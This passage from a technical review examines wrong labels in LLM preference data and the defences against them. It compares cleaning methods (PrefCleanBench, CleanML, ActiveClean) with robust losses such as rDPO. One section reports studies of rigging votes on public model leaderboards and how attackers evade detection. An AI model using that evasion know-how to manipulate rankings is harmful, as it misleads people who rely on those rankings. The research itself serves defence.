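where S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the highest score among the remaining records. The first term limits the harm from removing informative records, and the second limits the harm from any false labels that remain.

Without any defence, however, K false labels can change the average gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller than this bound. The formula therefore guarantees that the damage is limited but doesn't show that trimming reduces it. Trimming can still help if removing the records barely changes what the model would learn from clean data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it helped most when the false labels were concentrated among the high-scoring records. The outlier-resistant losses described earlier instead limit influence by giving less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability.

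Public rankings need limits on what companies submit as well as on votes. Under the usual Bradley–Terry ranking, a company could raise one model's position by submitting copies of others. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It reduced the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8 but increased the average from 2.74 to 2.81. A site can also refuse large numbers of similar models. To stop voters from flooding the site with prompts that suit one model, it can group prompts by language or subject and give each group equal weight.

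### Tests for coordinated voting

Voters who promote a particular model may leave a pattern across their votes even if no two votes contradict each other. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test for such patterns. The site estimates from past data how likely an ordinary visitor would be to make each of a voter's choices, then multiplies the probabilities. It compares the result with those of simulated ordinary voters and flags the most unusual 1%. Among 100,000 honest voters, the test would wrongly flag about 1,000.

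The test caught simulated attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model wasn't involved, but missed those who followed the public ranking then. The researchers therefore suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that the site can recognise anyone who copies its errors. Larger alterations make detection easier but give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) measured several defences in simulations. Temporarily suspending anyone who gave the same answer 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one crude form of manipulation. When attackers behaved like ordinary voters part of the time, the likelihood test's detection rate fell to 20%, and they kept more than 85% of their gain.

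The same study tested a filter that discards improbable votes without trying to identify the voters. Under the strictest setting, the site ignored any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning. The most effective forms of manipulation still raised a model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest setting. The filter also removes honest votes. If a model should win 80% of its comparisons with another, a fifth of the honest votes between them favor the weaker model, and discarding those votes makes the stronger model appear to win every time.

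Fleisig and colleagues warn that coordinated voting is hard to detect when a group shares the work or each member falsifies only some votes. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar and Rajkumar (2022) present an algorithm that produces a reliable ranking as long as honest voters outnumber malicious ones. They prove that when malicious voters are the majority, no algorithm using only the votes can guarantee more than a 50% chance of a satisfactory ranking. A small group could create enough accounts to form that majority, so the algorithm's guarantee depends on whether the site's operators can tell how many people are really voting.

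## Cleaning and robust training compared

A developer who suspects that a preference dataset contains wrong labels can clean it before training or train on it as it is with a noise-robust loss. Nobody has a correct version of the dataset to check the result against, so researchers train a model each way and compare the models' answers. Yeh and Li's benchmark PrefCleanBench, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, compares cleaning methods this way.

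### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

The methods differ mainly in how they choose suspect records. Two methods use GPT-4o to score both responses and flag the record if the rejected response scores higher. Two others use the reward-gap method described earlier, which flags the records where the preferred response has the smallest lead. Four methods use a committee of six public reward models and flag a record if all six, or at least four, depending on the method, score the rejected response higher.

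The other five methods use rougher indicators of quality. Two tag each prompt by what it asks for and keep 6,000 prompts, either those with the most tags or those with the most varied tags. The other three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response, using either the preferred response alone or the gap between the two responses.

Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the preferred responses in each cleaned dataset, then trained it with DPO on the pairs. A reward model outside the committee scored the resulting model's answers. The table gives the average scores.

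| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six models, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six models, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
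| Majority of six, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Cleaning raised the score in only 22 of the 52 cases. Removing the records that a majority of the committee opposed was the only method that helped on all four datasets, and it had the highest score on each.

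With other training algorithms, that method also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With four other base models, it helped every time on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

Small differences in the table could be due to chance, because Yeh and Li don't report repeated training runs. When they used the reward gap to remove 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of Anthropic-HH, the scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear trend. Across the two methods and four datasets they tested this way, removing 10% gave the highest average score in half the cases, although they conclude that removing 20% to 30% works best.

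One result on PKU-SafeRLHF is hard to explain. Removing only the records that all six models opposed roughly halved the score, but removing every record that a majority opposed, including the unanimous cases, raised it by a third. The same pattern appeared with two other scoring models, so the choice of scoring model is probably not the cause. Repeating the training would show whether the result came from one bad run.

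The results for the tags also cast some doubt on the idea that wrong labels are the main problem. These methods don't use the labels and keep fewer than 4% of Anthropic-HH's 160,800 training records, but they outperform most of the methods that use labels. Good prompts may matter more than correct labels. Training once through so few records also takes far fewer steps, which may itself improve the results. Removing the same number of records at random would separate these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include that test.

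### Removing a record or flipping its label

Five of the methods for choosing suspect data have both a removal version and a flipping version, which gives 20 comparisons. Removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of them. Removal improved on no cleaning in 13 of the 20 cases, and flipping did so in three.

Yeh and Li's explanation is that flipping repairs a record only if one response is better and the annotator chose the worse one. They read 50 HelpSteer2 records that the committee majority had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many flagged records had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses were often generic or made up, so neither label was worth learning. Some flagged labels were already correct, and flipping made them wrong.

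They offer a less convincing reason why the committee beats a single judge. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge picks one roughly at random and keeps about half of these records, while a committee splits and is more likely to remove them. But if six models vote at random, at least four oppose the label only 34% of the time. The committee would then remove fewer of these records than the single judge, so its advantage probably has another source.

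Removal can be better even when every record has a correct answer. The formula for how much extra data rDPO needs implies that N records with flip rate ε are worth roughly N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a method flags 200 records. If the remaining errors are random, the dataset is worth the following number of clean records:

| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Keep all | Remove flagged | Flip flagged |
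|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 360 | 338 | 194 |
| 50% | 360 | 450 | 360 |
| 70% | 360 | 578 | 578 |
| 90% | 360 | 722 | 846 |

In this example, removal is best when about 34% to 70% of the flagged labels are wrong, and flipping is best only above that range. Of the labels flagged by Min and colleagues' influence method, 47% are wrong, which is well within the range for removal.

Flipping should therefore do better when the flags are more reliable, which may be why it helped in Skywork-Reward-V2. It also helped in PLC-DPO, a method by Cho and colleagues that can reverse labels during training. The full method beat ordinary DPO 59% of the time, compared with 53% for a version that only gave doubtful records less weight. Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, where flipping was also less harmful in PrefCleanBench.

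### Cleaning with and without a robust loss

Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with eight algorithms, including rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels. We can therefore compare cleaning, which means removing the records that a majority of the committee opposed, with robust training and with both together.

| Training | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
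|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original data | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, cleaned data | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| rDPO, original data | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, cleaned data | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Without cleaning, rDPO scored below plain DPO on all four datasets. Cleaning improved both, but rDPO on cleaned data still scored below DPO on the original data.

Cleaning also helped rDPO about as much as it helped DPO on three of the datasets. If random flips were the main problem and rDPO had corrected for them, cleaning should have helped rDPO less. The committee was probably also removing other problems, such as records with bad prompts, which no correction for flipped labels can repair.

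This is weak evidence against robust losses in general. Yeh and Li used shared training settings for all eight algorithms, and their list of settings doesn't include a flip rate for rDPO, which can fail badly if that rate is wrong. Plain DPO scored highest on three of the four original datasets, which may mean the settings suited it.

The table also relies on one scoring model. For the main comparison of cleaning methods, Yeh and Li added two more, and majority removal again did best in most cases. But one of the added models comes from the same family as a committee member. If reward models share a bias toward a certain style, cleaning with six of them and scoring with a seventh will reward that style. Shared bias can't fully explain the results, though, because flipped labels agree completely with the committee, yet they halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF.

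As another check, GPT-4o compared the models' answers to 200 test prompts. Yeh and Li report how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied, so an equally good model would have a rate above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had a rate of at least 58%, although ten of them lowered the average score. People who judged 50 comparisons largely agreed with GPT-4o, but all 50 involved a single cleaning method on Anthropic-HH.

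The benchmark has no verified labels, so it can't measure how many wrong labels a method misses or how many correct ones it removes. It also doesn't test the database approach, because none of the 13 methods uses constraints between records. Even a method that looks for cycles would have found almost none in these datasets.

### What cleaning did for ordinary tables

Database researchers had already found that cleaning often fails to improve a model. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) tested cleaning methods on 14 datasets with seven kinds of machine learning model, repeating each experiment with 20 random train-test splits. They counted a change only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

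| Error type | Cleaning helped | No significant change | Cleaning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| Inconsistent spellings | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

For missing values, cleaning meant filling in the blanks instead of deleting the rows. The figures for outliers, spellings and duplicates also include experiments that cleaned the test data.

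Wrong labels are the type of error most like inconsistent preferences, and cleaning them hurt slightly more often than it helped. Most of these experiments used artificial errors in 5% of the labels. Only the clothing dataset had real labelling mistakes, and cleaning them hurt in nine of 14 experiments, including those that cleaned the test data. The software used a model's predictions to guess which labels were wrong. Correcting the labels by hand gave better results than automatic cleaning.

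More elaborate database methods had no clear advantage. HoloClean did no better than simple substitutes such as the column average, and hand-written denial constraints did no better than a program that merges similar spellings. Li and colleagues also compared cleaning with "robust" machine learning. For wrong labels, cleaning did better on 11 of 13 datasets and tied on the other two. But the robust method was an ordinary three-layer neural network without a loss designed for wrong labels, so the result is little evidence of how cleaning would compare with rDPO.

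Cleaning only part of a dataset can be worse than not cleaning it at all. *ActiveClean* (Krishnan, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which an error shifts some points on a graph sideways. The best-fitting line still has the right slope, but correcting just two of the shifted points makes it slope the wrong way.

The same thing could happen with preference labels. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 500 of 1,000 records, and annotators flip 20% of labels at random. The longer response still wins 500 times, because there are 100 errors in each direction. If a reviewer suspects a length bias and corrects the errors only in records where the longer response won, 100 labels change and the longer response now wins 400 times. The reviewer has halved the wrong labels but created a bias towards short answers.

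ActiveClean avoids this by choosing records with known probabilities, so it can correct for the uneven selection. It favours records that are likely to be dirty and to affect the model. After a person cleans a batch, the program updates the existing model instead of retraining it on a mixture of clean and dirty records. Krishnan and colleagues tested it on nearly 250,000 records of drug company payments to doctors, about 40,000 of which had inconsistencies such as several spellings of "Pfizer". A model trained on the original data detected 66% of disallowed payments, and one trained on fully cleaned data detected 97%. ActiveClean reached 80% after cleaning fewer than 1.6% of the records. Its guarantee applies only to models whose training has no false optima, which excludes language models.

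Recent evidence is also mixed. In *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models*, Berti-Equille (2026) studied models that make predictions from a table without further training. She tested versions of two published programs that search for the best sequence of cleaning steps, and neither made predictions materially more accurate than leaving the data alone. When she tried to train a program to choose the steps, three of seven ways of rewarding it led to useless strategies. For example, a program can score well by deleting every row with a missing value, because only easy cases remain.

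*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) found larger benefits from cleaning materials measurements collected from scientific papers. With errors in 15% of the records, cleaning brought a prediction model within about 3% of the accuracy it had on error-free data. Many of the errors shifted a value by a power of ten, which made them easy to recognise and correct, whereas a flipped preference label leaves no recognisable trace. Taking the median of repeated reports gave almost no protection because most materials appeared only once, much like pairs in Anthropic-HH.

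The same study shows why a developer should be more cautious about cleaning data that are already good. When 15% of records were wrong, 85% of the flags were correct, but when 5% of records were wrong, only 55% of the flags were. With no errors, the method still flagged 4.5% of records, and removing them made predictions slightly worse.

### Direct contests in 2026

Cho and colleagues compared several approaches across 57 combinations of training data, model and benchmark, using one fixed recipe. The table gives each method's win rate against ordinary DPO, so 50% means no improvement.

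| Method | How it treats doubtful labels | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | Corrects them during training | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| rDPO | Corrects the loss for a common flip rate | 55.5 | 36.9 |
| Dr. DPO | Guards against the worst plausible noise | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| γ-PO | Adjusts the target margin for each pair | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| RE-PO | Estimates annotators' reliability | 49.2 | 36.5 |
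| ROPO | Filters records and uses a robust loss | 46.7 | 12.7 |

The ranking depends heavily on the data. On the 21 tests that used UltraFeedback without added noise, ROPO averaged 59.6%, almost as much as PLC-DPO, and no other method exceeded 50.2%. ROPO's overall average was 46.7%, which implies that it averaged only about 39% on the other 36 tests. rDPO must have averaged at least 58% on those 36.

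Most of these scores come from one reward model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead judged 200 answers from the largest main test model, PLC-DPO led ROPO 56.75% to 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

RE-PO did poorly in Cho and colleagues' test, although Cao and colleagues had reported gains for it, the largest of which depended on a well-chosen starting reliability. Cho and colleagues trained largely on data without annotator IDs, so their test could show little of the benefit of knowing who gave each label. Each paper's method performed best in its own tests, which is common and a good reason to wait for an independent comparison.

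Luo and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between discarding records and correcting the loss, because they simulated data with known errors. They tuned every method on the same clean data.

| Method | Overall error, random flips | Error in direction, flips only on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.63 | 8.6° |
| rDPO | 0.41 | 8.4° |
| Discard suspect records | 0.41 | 5.4° |
| RW-DPO | 0.38 | 5.3° |
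| Correct labels throughout | 0.16 | 4.5° |

Discarding records and correcting the loss worked equally well when labels were flipped at random. When only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, discarding worked much better, because it found 94% of the flips and 95% of the records it discarded were flips. This suggests that cleaning has an advantage when the errors are obvious, but little advantage when they are mixed in with close calls.

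The flips were harder to find on a language model. RW-DPO, which weights each record, still did much better there than rDPO, but Luo and colleagues did not test a method that removed records instead.

Robust losses can also reduce accuracy when label errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic-HH to favour shorter responses. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a robust loss, predicted preferences less accurately than plain DPO.

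*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tests whether people's comparisons are better used for preference training or for repairing the example answers that a model learns from beforehand. To repair the examples, a judge compares each one with an answer from the model, and the better answer stays in the dataset. The model then trains again from the start.

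When small models supplied both the examples and the comparisons, DPO brought little or no improvement, while repairing the examples helped in mathematics, programming and safe instruction-following. The results were similar when people working under time pressure supplied the data. DPO worked when the comparisons were reliable. With unreliable comparisons, it needed a strong penalty to keep the model from learning the judges' mistakes, but that penalty also kept the model from unlearning the mistakes in the examples.

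### What each approach costs

The next table uses Yeh and Li's figures for cleaning Anthropic-HH. For comparison, fine-tuning one model and training it with DPO took them less than 14 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H200 processor.

| Approach | Extra human labels | Extra computation | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | None | About $350 in fees | All suspects, if removed |
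| Committee of six | None | Under 24 GPU-hours | All suspects, if removed |
| Reward gap | None | Under 64 GPU-hours | A share the developer chooses |
| rDPO | A trusted set to estimate the flip rate | Almost none | None |
| RW-DPO | None | Almost none | None, though some count for less |
| Dawid–Skene | Several votes per pair, with annotator IDs | Little | None, unless the developer drops ties |

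*PORT* (2026) objects that filtering with a reward model brings back the computation that DPO was meant to avoid, and discards a whole pair even when only part of a response is at fault. The extra computation is a minor drawback, since a developer can clean a dataset once and train many models on it. A robust loss needs little computation but uses the records less efficiently. By the formula above, rDPO gets the value of about 360 clean records from 1,000 with a flip rate of 0.2, whereas perfect removal of the flipped records would leave 800.

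RW-DPO's weights take little compute, but they depend on a model that has already learned something. Between 17% and 42% of the labels RW-DPO flagged after one pass through the data were real flips, depending on the flip rate, and between 24% and 50% were after a second pass.

Losing records matters most in small datasets. Statistical uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so removing 30% of the records raises uncertainty by about 20%. That increase is probably acceptable for Anthropic-HH, which has 160,800 records. HelpSteer2 has only 8,677, and eight of the 13 cleaning methods lowered its score.
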